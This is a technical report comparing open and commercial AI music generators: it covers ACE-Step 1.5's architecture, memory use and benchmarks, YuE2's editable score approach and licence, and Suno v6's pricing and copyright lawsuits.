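ACE-Step 1.5 is the closest precedent for the planned open version, because ACE built it for ordinary graphics cards and released the weights for free. It came out in early 2026, about nine months after ACE-Step v1. It makes songs from 10 seconds to 10 minutes, with lyrics in more than 50 languages. ACE advertises that it runs in less than 4 GB of VRAM, but this is true only of a reduced setup, and ACE measured the model's quality on a larger one.

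### The planner and the renderer

ACE-Step v1 needed finished lyrics and a description of the style. In version 1.5, according to the technical report by Gong and colleagues, a language model plans the song and a diffusion transformer then renders the plan as audio.

The planner comes in three sizes (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B), which ACE trained from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Given a request like "a sad song about moving house", it can write:

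1. The tempo, key, length and sections, in a plain-text format with labelled values.
2. The lyrics, and a caption that describes the style and instruments more fully than the user did.
3. Audio codes, a rough sketch of the sound with five codes for each second of music.

Each code is one of about 64,000 possibilities, or 16 bits. A four-minute song gets 1,200 codes, or 2.4 kilobytes. That is enough for the outline of a melody and rhythm but far too little for the tone of a voice, so the renderer has to supply the rest.

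The renderer has about 2 billion parameters and starts from noise, as v1 did. It works on a compressed waveform instead of v1's spectrogram. The new autoencoder reduces each second of stereo sound from 96,000 numbers to 1,600. To save computation, half of the transformer's layers compare each moment only with nearby ones, and the other half compare it with the whole song.

A user can change the tempo or rewrite a verse in this plan, but can't change a single chord as they could in a score, because the audio codes aren't readable. ACE Music v1 added the ability to change individual chords.

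It is unclear how much writing a musical score first improves the sound. The closest evidence is in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has four co-authors from ACE and describes a StepFun model that can write a score before the audio or skip that stage. On SongBench, an automatic test with a scale from 1 to 10, the model averaged 6.64 without a score and 6.67 with one. The average rose to 6.72 when a separate language model revised the score before the audio was made.

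These gains are small, and the team also used SongBench to select training songs. If ACE Music v1 behaves similarly, its score stage matters more for editing than for sound quality, and a lightweight version without that stage could still sound good.

### Reinforcement learning without an outside judge

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Music developers often base the rule on listeners' preferences. Gong and colleagues wanted to avoid the biases of an outside judge, so they calculated the scores from the model itself.

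The renderer's score is based on its attention map, a table of how strongly each piece of the lyrics influences each moment of the audio. When the singing follows the lyrics, the strong values form a line from the first word to the last. The score is higher if the line covers most of the words, keeps moving forward and stands out clearly. ACE reports that the score has a correlation of over 95% with human judgments of how well the singing matches the lyrics.

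The planner can also work in reverse and describe a song from its audio codes. ACE used this to check whether the codes fit the request, with a measure called pointwise mutual information:

score = log p(description, given the codes) − log p(description)

Suppose the description "pop song" has a probability of 10% without the codes and 12% with them. The score is log(1.2), or about 0.18. If "reggae with accordion" goes from 0.01% to 1%, the score is log(100), or about 4.6. Codes that would suit almost any request therefore score low. In the final rating, style and atmosphere count for 50%, lyrics for 30%, and details like tempo and key for 20%.

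Of the models people can download, only the planners went through this training. In the project's README, Gong and colleagues mark all three planners as trained with reinforcement learning and none of the renderers. Their comparison with Suno also used a renderer without it. An early copy of the README listed another 8-step renderer as "To be released". This may have been a renderer trained with reinforcement learning, but the later README doesn't list it.

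The README's abstract still presents reinforcement learning as a central feature, so anyone judging the planned open version should check the list of downloads as well as the method description.

### Editing and LoRAs

The renderer can edit recordings because it accepts a source recording and a mask that marks which parts to change. Different combinations of these inputs let the same network perform several tasks.

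| Function | What the user provides | Result | Available in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | A song | The same melody and rhythm with new voices or instruments | All renderers |
| Repainting | A song and a marked stretch | The same song with that stretch regenerated | All renderers |
| Extraction | A full mix | One instrument or the voice | Base renderer only |
| Layering | An existing track | The track with an added instrument | Base renderer only |
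| Completion | A single part | A full arrangement around it | Base renderer only |

The rough audio codes are useful for making covers because they keep the original song's tune and rhythm but lose most of the singer's tone. ACE's program reduces the song to these codes, and the renderer then creates a new voice.

The model can also write a backing track for a recorded vocal. This probably uses completion, in which case a singer would need the base renderer. The base renderer takes 50 steps, and ACE rates its quality "medium", against "very high" for the 8-step turbo version. The turbo version is the fastest, but it lacks some of the functions that musicians might want most.

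ACE also released tools for training LoRAs. It says eight songs, 12 GB of VRAM and an hour on an RTX 3090 are enough. A songwriter could train one on their own recordings and keep the recordings at home. ACE's figures don't show how good the result would be, and training on eight similar songs may make the model's output repetitive.

### How ACE made it light

ACE combined several methods. Distillation saves time, while most of the others save memory.

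The slower renderers take 50 steps. At each step the network typically runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the song follows the prompt more closely. The turbo renderer takes 8 steps with one run each, so it needs 8 runs instead of the typical 100.

ACE trained the turbo renderer to imitate the slow one's results in far fewer steps. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell generated music from real music, and the turbo renderer learned to produce music that the discriminator would classify as real. Gong and colleagues write that the turbo renderer ended up better than the slow one, partly because the discriminator sharpened the sound.

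The team also changed where the steps fall. A setting called shift moves more of them to the noisy early stage, when the overall shape of the song forms. In its usual form, the formula is:

new noise level = s × σ / (1 + (s − 1) × σ)

With s = 3, the halfway point moves from 50% noise to 75%. ACE picked s at random from 1, 2 and 3 to train the turbo renderer on a wider range of noisy songs.

The technical report gives the speedup from distillation as over 100 times in one place and 200 times in another. Cutting the number of runs from 100 to 8 accounts for a speedup of only 12.5 times, so the rest must come from other changes or a slower starting point.

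#### Getting below 4 GB

At 16 bits per weight, the 2B renderer takes 4 GB and the 1.7B planner 3.4 GB, or 7.4 GB if both stay loaded. The full system is somewhat larger because it includes other networks. Qayyum, in *ACE-Step 1.5 Turbo*, a version of the model for web browsers, lists the sizes of everything except the planner:

| Part | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 3.02 GB |
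| Encoders, which turn inputs such as text into numbers | 2.56 GB |
| Audio autoencoder | 0.17 GB |
| 1.7B planner (calculated) | 3.40 GB |
| Total | 9.15 GB |

The transformer's 3.02 GB corresponds to about 1.5B parameters, so ACE's "2B" probably includes some of the encoders.

ACE-Step's *GPU Compatibility Guide* describes how the program adapts to a 4 GB card:

1. It turns the planner off, which leaves 5.75 GB.
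2. It stores weights in 8 bits, which would cut the transformer to about 1.5 GB.
3. It keeps each part in the computer's ordinary memory until the card needs it. The largest part is then the encoders, at 2.56 GB or less.
4. It decodes the audio in small pieces, on the main processor if necessary.
5. It makes one song at a time, up to six minutes long.

This leaves more than 1 GB for working memory, so the claim of under 4 GB is plausible. DiffSynth-Studio, a separate program, can run the model with as little as 3 GB, also without the planner.

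On graphics cards with little memory, the program moves the transformer out of VRAM between steps. If the connection carries 12 GB a second, loading 1.5 GB takes about an eighth of a second, which would add one second over eight steps and about six over 50. Distillation therefore also helps with memory indirectly, because taking fewer steps makes the repeated loading tolerable.

Losing the planner matters more than the extra wait, because someone with a 4 GB card has to write the lyrics and a good caption or get them from another program.

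| VRAM | Planner ACE recommends |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 GB | None |
| 6 to 12 GB | 0.6B |
| 12 to 24 GB | 1.7B |
| 24 GB or more | 4B |

ACE tested the model's quality with the 1.7B planner, which it recommends for graphics cards with at least 12 GB of memory. The claims of "under 4 GB" and of quality close to Suno's therefore describe different setups. The same could easily be true of the claims made for the planned version.

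### How fast it is

ACE advertises that the model generates a full song in less than 2 seconds on an A100 and less than 10 seconds on an RTX 3090, but doesn't give the song length or settings for either figure. The fastest result in the technical report is about one second for a 240-second song on an A100, with 8 steps. The README also gives a range of 0.5 to 10 seconds on the A100, depending on the number of steps and whether the planner is on.

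The planner could account for much of that range because it generates its codes one after another. At a hypothetical 150 codes per second, the 1,200 codes for a four-minute song would take 8 seconds, far longer than the rendering.

AMD published much slower results for its own hardware. Its Radeon AI PRO R9700 card generated music about 4 times faster than real time, and its Ryzen AI Max+ platform about 1.8 times. Converted to a four-minute song, the figures look like this:

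| Hardware | Time for a four-minute song |
|---|---|
| A100, 8 steps | About 1 second |
| RTX 3090 | Under 10 seconds, if ACE's "full song" is four minutes |
| Radeon AI PRO R9700 | About 1 minute |
| Ryzen AI Max+ | About 2 minutes 13 seconds |

The R9700 is a recent professional card, so the sixtyfold gap between it and the A100 probably reflects different software and settings more than the chips. AMD had a strong incentive to show its hardware at its best, so its customers should expect a wait closer to a minute, which is still shorter than the song.

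ACE-Step v1 took 19 seconds to generate a four-minute song on an RTX 3090 at its faster setting. Version 1.5 is probably about twice as fast on that card, a much smaller improvement than "200 times" suggests.

### The larger XL version

On 2 April 2026 ACE released ACE-Step 1.5 XL, which has a renderer of about 4B parameters and works with the same planners. With 8-bit weights and parts of the model kept in ordinary memory, XL needs at least 12 GB of VRAM, though the GPU guide calls 12 to 16 GB marginal. Without these measures it needs 20 GB, and ACE recommends 24 GB for the full setup with the 4B planner.

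ACE lists the XL weights as about 9 GB in the README, but as 18.8 GB at 16 bits on ACE-Step's page for the base XL model. The second figure is probably the 32-bit size, mislabeled, because the same page lists the stored weights as 32-bit. At 4 bytes each, 18.8 GB holds 4.7B parameters, which would take 9.4 GB at 16 bits.

It is not clear how much the larger renderer helps. ACE rates the slower XL versions one level above their 2B counterparts, but rates the XL and 2B turbo versions the same, "very high". No known listening test compares the two sizes.

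Results from StepFun's music model also suggest that a larger renderer isn't always better. Feng and colleagues trained renderers with 0.9B, 4B and 8B parameters to restore music from the same audio codes, and the smallest did best on five of six measures. They attribute this to information lost in the codes, which no renderer could recover. ACE-Step's renderer has other inputs, so the result may not transfer exactly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a small version of ACE Music v1 would sound bad.

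### The comparison with Suno v5

Gong and colleagues compared ACE-Step 1.5 with five commercial and five open models on prompts covering 20 styles, in Chinese and English. The table below gives the main results.

| Measure | ACE-Step 1.5 | Suno v5 | ACE-Step v1 | LeVo | HeartMuLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioBox: enjoyment | 7.42 | 7.69 | 7.22 | 7.61 | 7.66 |
| AudioBox: usefulness | 8.09 | 7.87 | 7.52 | 7.78 | 7.89 |
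| AudioBox: complexity | 6.47 | 6.51 | 6.50 | 5.92 | 6.15 |
| AudioBox: production quality | 8.35 | 8.29 | 7.76 | 8.31 | 8.25 |
| SongEval: coherence | 4.72 | 4.72 | 3.99 | 3.55 | 4.68 |
| SongEval: musicality | 4.67 | 4.62 | 3.73 | 3.35 | 4.55 |
| SongEval: memorability | 4.72 | 4.71 | 3.85 | 3.32 | 4.69 |
| SongEval: clarity | 4.66 | 4.63 | 3.78 | 3.31 | 4.55 |
| SongEval: naturalness | 4.59 | 4.56 | 3.68 | 3.20 | 4.45 |
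| Match to requested style | 39.1 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| Match to lyrics | 26.3 | 34.2 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 28.6 |

AudioBox Aesthetics is a model from Meta that predicts how people would rate a recording. SongEval predicts ratings of whole songs. ACE calculated the last two rows with its own models.

The 8.09 is the AudioBox score for content usefulness, which measures how useful a recording would be as material for other work. Several blogs have reported it as a SongEval score, but every SongEval score in the comparison is below 5. *ACE-Step v1.5 review*, for example, cites it as the first time an open model has been competitive with a top commercial system on SongEval.

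The mistake probably comes from the table's two rows of headings. On the Gong and colleagues project page, the upper row reads AudioBox, SongEval, style and lyrics, and AudioBox spans the first four columns. Someone who copies the table without preserving the width of those headings will see the second number, 8.09, under the second heading, SongEval, although it is an AudioBox score.

Read correctly, the table still shows a large improvement over v1, especially in how well the singing matches the lyrics. ACE-Step 1.5's lead over Suno v5 is much weaker. It is at most 0.05 points on SongEval, with a tie on coherence, and the report gives no margins of error. Suno is clearly better at following the requested style and lyrics. That result is fairly credible even though ACE built the measures, since any bias would more likely favour ACE.

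ACE-Step 1.5 also ranked eighth of the eleven models on enjoyment, the AudioBox score that seems closest to what listeners care about. HeartMuLa, another open model, beat it on both enjoyment and lyrics.

### Why listeners may disagree with the scores

In *CMI-RewardBench*, a benchmark for automatic music judges, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how often these scores match people's choice between two tracks, where random guessing would match 50% of the time. They used 1,340 votes from the Music Arena site and 500 comparisons from their own collection, CMI-Pref.

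| Automatic score | Agreement with Music Arena votes | Agreement with CMI-Pref votes |
|---|---|---|
| AudioBox: enjoyment | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| AudioBox: usefulness | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| AudioBox: complexity | 58.7% | 59.0% |
| AudioBox: production quality | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| SongEval | 73.9% | 72.4% |

The better scores are useful, and people don't fully agree with each other either. When other annotators rejudged the CMI-Pref test pairs, they matched the original choice on musicality 75.2% of the time. But Ma and colleagues removed ties from the Music Arena votes, which made that test easier. CMI-Pref also includes models of very different quality, from early research systems to Suno v5. Choosing between two strong models with nearly equal scores is probably harder.

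Averaging over many songs cancels random errors, but if a metric consistently overrates one kind of sound, a model that produces it will still get a better average. AudioBox and SongEval also rate only the audio, so a beautiful jazz ballad could score highly even if the user had asked for heavy metal.

ACE's table marks higher complexity scores as better, but Feng and colleagues explain that the score describes how many kinds of sound a recording contains, not how good it is. A solo piano piece, for example, should score low. ACE-Step v1 ranked second of eleven on complexity, though it was weak on most of the other measures.

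Automatic scores and blind votes ranked StepFun's model differently. It beat Suno V5.5, Suno V5, Mureka V9 and MiniMax Music 3 on the other three AudioBox scores, but came fourth in preliminary blind votes at Artificial Analysis, with 1105 points, behind Suno V5.5 and Mureka. The two tests used different prompts, and in the blind test each model had to write its own lyrics, which may explain part of the difference. Automatic tests can also disagree with each other. Mureka V9 came last on all three of those AudioBox scores but first on every measure in SongBench, the other automatic test.

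#### Blind tests of ACE-Step 1.5

StepFun, which co-developed ACE-Step 1.5, ran the only known blind test of the model. Listeners compared pairs of songs made from the same prompts and lyrics, and ACE-Step 1.5 ranked between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5. The technical report doesn't give the scores, the number of votes or the number of listeners. The result is believable, but it's impossible to tell whether the model was nearly level with v5 or barely ahead of v4.5.

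There is no known independent result to check it against. Artificial Analysis had 13 models on its vocal list in early November, but not ACE-Step 1.5. If StepFun's ranking is right, ACE-Step 1.5 would probably have scored below 1105 in the preliminary votes, because Suno V5 did. That suggests a considerable gap between ACE's best-known small model and ACE Music v1, though the preliminary and November scores may not be on exactly the same scale.

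### What ACE released

Sources give either 28 January or 3 February 2026 as the release date. The model's Hugging Face page already existed in late January, since ACE-Step edited it about a week before 4 February (*Update README.md*). ACE may have announced the release more widely a few days later.

The early README still marked the 4B planner "To be released", and XL came out about two months after the initial release.

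| Part | Available? |
|---|---|
| 2B renderers: base, fine-tuned and turbo | Yes |
| 0.6B and 1.7B planners | Yes |
| 4B planner | Yes, but not at first |
| XL renderers | Yes, from 2 April 2026 |
| Renderer trained with reinforcement learning | Not on ACE's list |
| Code for generating, editing and training LoRAs | Yes |
| Technical report | Yes |
| Training data | No |

The licence is MIT, which allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. A Hugging Face user points out in *Please add a LICENSE file to the weights repo* that the licence file is with the code on GitHub, while the page with the weights has only an MIT label. The licence covers "the Software", which doesn't obviously include weights stored elsewhere. ACE's intention to cover the weights seems clear enough for a hobbyist, but a company's lawyers might want the file.

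ACE makes a much stronger claim about the training data than it did for v1. On the model's page, Gong and colleagues describe the data as legally compliant and list professionally licensed tracks, royalty-free and public-domain music, and synthetic audio made from MIDI files, which store notes for software instruments to play. They also say users can use the songs they generate commercially.

There isn't enough information to check this, because ACE doesn't name the companies that licensed the music or say how much came from each source. The collection has 27 million samples, compared with 1.8 million pieces for v1, and the technical report explains in detail how the team labelled it but not where the recordings came from. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe 5 million samples, then trained smaller models on those descriptions to label the whole collection.

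A list of licensors would be good evidence for the claim. The claim would be less credible if the model could reproduce well-known commercial recordings from a short prompt. For now, a business that uses the songs relies on ACE's word, and the README disclaims responsibility for copyright violations.

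## YuE2, an open model that writes a score first (September 2026)

YuE2 is the public model whose method is closest to that of ACE Music v1. It writes a readable score, turns it into a finished song with vocals, and runs on one gaming graphics card. Multimodal Art Projection (M-A-P), a research community, released it on 10 September 2026, about two months before ACE promised its own open version.

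ACE contributed to YuE2. Ruibin Yuan, now ACE's chief scientist, leads YuE2 and led the first YuE model, which Yuan, Lin and colleagues describe in *YuE*. The YuE2 paper from M-A-P lists ACE Studio among Yuan's affiliations. Junyan Jiang, who worked on the model, and Joe Guo, probably the founder Guo Jing, are also listed under ACE Studio. But YuE2 isn't an ACE product. Both corresponding authors are at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and people from StepFun, Stanford and New York University also contributed.

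### From score to sound

The user supplies lyrics and a description of the style. A single network with about 3.58B parameters then works in three stages:

1. It writes the score, with the tempo, key, sections, chords, and the vocal and instrumental melodies.
2. It writes 25 music tokens for each second of the song. These carry details that are awkward to put in a score.
3. It starts from noise and refines the whole song at once, and a decoder turns the result into stereo sound.

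A four-minute song gets 6,000 music tokens, five times as many as the audio codes in ACE-Step 1.5. In the notation of probability, the three stages look like this:

p(score, tokens, sound) = p(score, tokens) × p(sound, given score and tokens)

Every term also depends on the user's lyrics and style. The network writes the score first, so a user can replace the score and have the network produce the rest.

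*Music Circuit* (2026), a study of how to control such models, points out that the style description can affect all three stages. Asking for jazz may therefore change the chords as well as the instruments. Someone who wants the same tune in a new style should supply the score too.

Ordinary recordings don't come with scores, so M-A-P built a transcriber, SheetSage2, to write them for the 346,000 hours of training music. Its transcriptions of vocal melodies reached about 83% on a test set of Japanese pop songs and 67% on one of rock songs, so YuE2 learned from scores with a fair number of mistakes.

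### One line of ABC notation

YuE2 writes its scores in the plain-text format ABC. Here is a short invented example:

```
M:4/4
L:1/8
K:C
"C" C2 E2 G4 | "Am" A2 G2 E4 |
```

The first three lines set four beats to a bar, an eighth note as the basic length, and the key of C major. In the tune, letters name the notes and numbers give their lengths, so G4 is a G that lasts four eighth notes, or two beats. The letters in quotation marks are chords, and a vertical line ends each bar.

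Changing G4 to A4 makes the singer hold an A, one whole tone higher, for the same two beats. The other notes in the score don't change. A isn't in the C chord, so the user might also change "C" to "Am", which contains all three notes in the bar. Changing G4 to G2 would be a mistake because it would leave the bar one beat short.

The score contains the melody and chords but no drum part, so a user who dislikes a drum fill has to change the style description or try again.

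### How closely the recording follows the score

M-A-P tested this by generating 384 songs with their scores, transcribing the songs and comparing the transcriptions with the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the melodies matched at 0.95 and the chords at 0.92. When the team compared each score with a different song made from the same prompt and lyrics, the match fell to 0.22 for melody and 0.25 for chords, which shows that the score determines the tune.

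The team also edited scores and regenerated the songs with the same lyrics, style and random seed. Melody and rhythm edits changed up to four bars of the first chorus, while chord edits extended to matching phrases elsewhere.

| Edit | Edit followed | Unedited melody kept | Unedited chords kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Chords | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| Rhythm | 73% | 94% | 93% |

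This is good enough to be useful, though a user who changes five notes should expect about one to come out wrong. YuE2 also regenerates the whole recording after each edit. The last two columns count only notes and chords, so they don't show whether the singer's voice or the sound of the drums stayed the same. That is also unclear for ACE Music v1.

A score helps with covers too. M-A-P had YuE2 and ACE-Step 1.5 make new versions of 948 existing songs, then used a search system to look for other recordings of the same song. The top result was correct for 71% of YuE2's covers and 2.4% of ACE-Step's. The team tried only one configuration of ACE-Step, with its planner off, so other settings might do better. But a gap that large suggests ACE-Step's rough audio codes often lose the tune.

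### How far this matches Symbolic CoT

YuE2 has all the capabilities ACE has disclosed for Symbolic CoT, including letting an outside language model revise the score. M-A-P demonstrated this with *The Last Train*, for which a researcher and a language model turned a Mandarin pop song into English jazz in nine steps, and the researcher chose the final recording by ear. The demonstration resembles ACE's medley with Claude.

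The names are similar too. In the instructions on M-A-P's *YuE2-3B*, the page for the main model, the setting that controls score planning is called "cot". Its options are melody and chords, melody only, or no score.

None of this shows that the two models share code or weights. "CoT" is a common abbreviation in AI, and ACE may have used the same idea to build a separate model with different data.

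The idea is also older than either model. *Via Score to Performance* (2025) presented BACH, a "compose-first, perform-later" song generator whose score people could edit. BACH relied on outside tools to produce the voices and instruments, according to M-A-P, whereas YuE2 composes and performs in one network. Still, BACH is another reason to doubt 量子位's description of Symbolic CoT as ACE's original invention.

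### Whether the score improves the song

YuE2 can skip the score, which allows a fair comparison between songs made with and without one. M-A-P generated both kinds from the same 192 prompts and had experts compare them without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the song made with a score in 49.3% of 211 judgments and the one made without in 34.6%, and called the rest ties.

If each tie counts as half a win, the score-first songs won 57.3% of comparisons, with a 95% range of 52.1% to 62.6%. On the usual Elo scale, that is an advantage of about 51 points, with a range of about 15 to 90. ACE Music v1 leads Suno v6 by 16 points. If its score stage helps by a similar amount, a lightweight version without that stage would probably fall behind Suno v6.

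This is better evidence than the tiny gains StepFun measured when its model wrote a score, because M-A-P asked people while StepFun used an automatic test. The two models also differ in many other ways, so we can still only guess how much ACE Music v1 would benefit.

### The comparison with Suno v5

M-A-P advertises YuE2 as a rival to Suno v5. It bases the claim on WildSongBench, a set of 192 real user requests, roughly half in Chinese and half in English. In the standard test, each model made two songs per request, and the team kept the one whose lyrics a speech recognizer transcribed with fewer errors. YuE2 also got a second entry, "best-of-8", for which the team kept one of eight songs.

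| Model | Songs to choose from | SongBench average | SongEval average | Errors in sung lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2, best-of-8 | 8 | 6.96 | 4.30 | 9.8% |
| Suno v5 | 2 | 6.87 | 4.36 | 8.1% |
| YuE2 | 2 | 6.73 | 4.26 | 8.4% |
| Suno v6 | 2 | 6.56 | 4.31 | 7.6% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 2 | 6.01 | 3.85 | 7.5% |

Suno v5 beats YuE2 on both automatic scores when each model has two songs. YuE2 leads on SongBench only with eight songs to choose from.

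Best-of-8 makes a model look better for two reasons. The first is that the model gets more attempts. If song quality follows a bell curve, the best of eight songs is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of two is 0.6 above.

The second is that the team chose songs mainly by SongBench's musicality score and then reported SongBench scores for the chosen songs. Choosing this way favors songs that SongBench happens to overrate, as well as better songs. Suppose all eight songs deserve exactly 6.0, but SongBench's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the eight scores would average about 6.4, even though no song is better than the others.

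The results suggest this happened. Choosing from eight songs instead of two raised YuE2's SongBench musicality score by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Its SongEval score, which wasn't used to choose the song, rose by only 0.03.

#### What the experts preferred

The listening test is more informative. M-A-P paid 62 people with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research to compare songs without seeing the models' names. They had to hear at least 30 seconds of each song, three times the minimum at Artificial Analysis, and M-A-P repeated some questions without telling them, to check that their answers were consistent. The table gives YuE2's share of overall preferences, again counting a tie as half a win.

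| Opponent | YuE2, best of two | YuE2, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v4.5 | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| Suno v5 | 45.8% | 50.2% |
| Suno v5.5 | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Suno v6 | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| Suno v6-wild | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| Mureka 9 | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| Average | 48.0% | 48.4% |

The margin of error is about 4 points for the averages and roughly 6 to 9 for the other figures. YuE2 is therefore close to Suno v5, and the 45.8% from the standard test is the fairer number. The extra six songs barely changed the average, which suggests the automatic judge wasn't picking the songs experts liked best.

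The experts also disagreed with SongBench about Suno. SongBench rates Suno v6 well below v5, but v6 was much harder for YuE2 to beat.

A 40% share against Suno v6 corresponds to a deficit of about 70 Elo points. If Artificial Analysis' evaluators had the same taste as M-A-P's experts, YuE2 would score around 1075 on the vocal list, about 85 points below ACE Music v1. This estimate is rough, partly because YuE2 needs finished lyrics, while the list tests models that write their own lyrics.

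Home users won't get the best-of-8 results automatically, because the program makes one song at a time and leaves them to pick the best. Making eight songs would take over nine minutes on the card M-A-P tested.

### Running it at home

On an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory, YuE2 took 71.04 seconds to make a 214.85-second song, according to M-A-P's model page. These figures are averages over 32 songs and exclude the time to load the model. YuE2 therefore runs about three times faster than real time, and roughly 36 times faster than the first YuE did when ACE measured it on the same type of card.

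The first YuE model was much less practical. It needed several RTX 4090s to generate full songs, and one 24 GB card was enough only for short excerpts, according to heise online's *Open source music generator "YuE" creates songs offline from song lyrics*.

Writing the score takes little of the generation time. It adds about 8 seconds for a song of this length, judging by M-A-P's average times with and without a score.

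Memory use peaked at 11.18 GiB (about 12 GB) in the 32-song test and 14.08 GiB (about 15 GB) in a separate test with the longest input the model accepts. M-A-P recommends a 24 GB card, but based on these figures, a 16 GB card could work. A 12 GB card would have very little memory to spare, even for an average song.

ACE-Step 1.5 can run in less than 4 GB of memory. YuE2 needs far more than that, but about as much as ACE recommends for running ACE-Step 1.5 with the 1.7B planner.

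M-A-P measured YuE2 without quantization. Volunteers at audio.cpp, a project for running audio models, have since published an 8-bit version. It should shrink the weights from about 7.2 GB to 3.8 GB, which might bring the total memory for an average song below 9 GB. ACE could also quantize a model of similar size, so the score stage alone is no reason to expect the planned open version to need expensive hardware.

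### A stricter licence

The weights have a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets people download, share and modify them for non-commercial purposes if they credit the makers and note any changes. ACE's own open models have permissive licences, which allow almost any use.

| Licence | Models | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | ACE-Step 1.5 | Yes | Keep the licence notice |
| Apache 2.0 | ACE-Step v1, first YuE | Yes | Keep notices and mark changed files; also grants patent rights |
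| CC BY-NC 4.0 | YuE2 | No | Give credit and note changes |

The app developer therefore can't use YuE2, and the café owner would be taking a legal risk. It is less clear whether someone may later sell a song they made for fun, because the licence covers the weights and doesn't directly address the songs. Compressing the model doesn't remove the restriction, and audio.cpp's version has the same licence.

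YuE2's weights are open, but the restriction also keeps it from being open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that people can use a system for any purpose.

M-A-P's *YuE-s1-0.5B*, a small first-generation model, still has an Apache 2.0 licence, so the project's licensing became stricter as its models improved. ACE could easily tighten its licensing too, since a non-commercial licence would let it give the lightweight version to hobbyists while still charging businesses. If ACE built that version from YuE2's weights, it might also need the other rights holders' permission to use a more permissive licence.

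## Suno v6 and what a free downloadable rival would change

Suno is an American company whose website and phone app turn a prompt or lyrics into a finished song, much as ACE Music does. It launched its current models, v6, on 9 September 2026. They run only on Suno's servers, and each plan limits how many songs a user can make and download. A free, downloadable version of ACE Music v1 would have no such limits, but users would need a suitable computer, and it would probably be weaker than the hosted version.

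### What Suno sells

*Introducing v6*, by Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), describes three v6 models. The flagship, v6, is designed to produce reliable and polished songs. The less predictable v6-wild suits people looking for ideas. Both require a paid plan, while v6-mini is faster and available to everyone.

Suno users can edit a song with ordinary sentences, such as asking for a gospel choir in the chorus or replacing one word of the lyrics, and Suno promises to leave the rest alone. Most people would find this easier than correcting notes in ACE's editable score, though a score lets a musician specify exactly which chord should change. There are no known figures on how well Suno preserves the rest of a song during an edit.

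Since 3 September, Suno has also limited how many songs people can download, a change it announced in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Pro subscribers previously had no download limit, according to the trade publication Music Business Worldwide.

The table compares Suno's plans with ACE's. The Suno prices come from Blanco's *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (2026) and CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026), both published after the v6 launch.

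| Plan | Monthly price | Songs a user can make | Downloads | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno Free | $0 | 10 a day | 7 in total | No |
| Suno Pro | $10, or $8 billed yearly | 500 a month | 20 a month | Yes |
| Suno Premier | $30, or $24 billed yearly | 2,000 a month | 60 a month; no limit in Suno Studio | Yes |
| ACE Music free | $0 | 10 a day | None | No |
| ACE Music Creator | $9.90 | 500 a month | No known separate limit | Yes |

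Suno Studio is the company's browser-based music production program. The price tracker Toolradar also lists a Platinum plan with 120 downloads for $120 a month, but Suno's August announcement doesn't mention it.

According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, one song counts as one download, even if the user saves it in several formats or as separate tracks for the voice and instruments. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. People who cancel can still play and share their songs on Suno, but the free plan's download limit applies, so someone with 200 songs is better off saving the ones they want before cancelling.

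Suno also sells extra downloads. According to Mubert, a competitor, Suno's help pages gave no price for them in mid-October, and newer free accounts get only occasional trial downloads. The figure of seven in the table may therefore be out of date for new users.

Suno is far larger than ACE. 网易 reports that by February 2026 more than 100 million people had used it and over 2 million were paying subscribers. Users made more than 7 million songs a day. Annual revenue was about $300 million, or $12.50 a month per subscriber, so most subscribers probably have the Pro plan. *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (中财网, 28 November 2026) gives nearly the same figures, probably because Suno hasn't published newer ones.

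### Licensing deals and open lawsuits

Suno developed v6 with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). Warner, one of the three major record companies, settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025. BMG is a large label and music publisher, and Believe distributes music for independent artists.

Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 from scratch on different data than it used for its earlier models. The data includes licensed material from the partners and users' preferences, but nothing from Universal or Sony, the other two majors. Suno collects the preferences by making two versions of each song and recording which one the user likes better.

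Universal and Sony dispute that this solves the problem. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). One possible route is through the old models, since users would have been choosing between songs those models had made.

The two companies are suing Suno in two cases, and neither had ended at last report. Songwriters' organisations and others have brought more.

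| Who sued | Where and when | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first case | Boston, June 2024 | Heading for a ruling on fair use |
| Universal and Sony, second case | United States, 18 September 2026 | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October |
| GEMA, for German songwriters | Munich | Suno lost on 31 July 2026 |
| Koda, for Danish songwriters | Copenhagen, November 2025 | Open in September |
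| SOCAN, for Canadian songwriters | Federal Court of Canada, 2 September 2026 | Open in September |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | 17 August 2026 | Open in September |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | 1 September 2026 | Proposed class action over names and likenesses |

In the first case, Suno has admitted using the program YT-DLP to take audio from YouTube for training. Its main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Suno wants the second case to wait until the court rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). It is unclear whether the judge has agreed.

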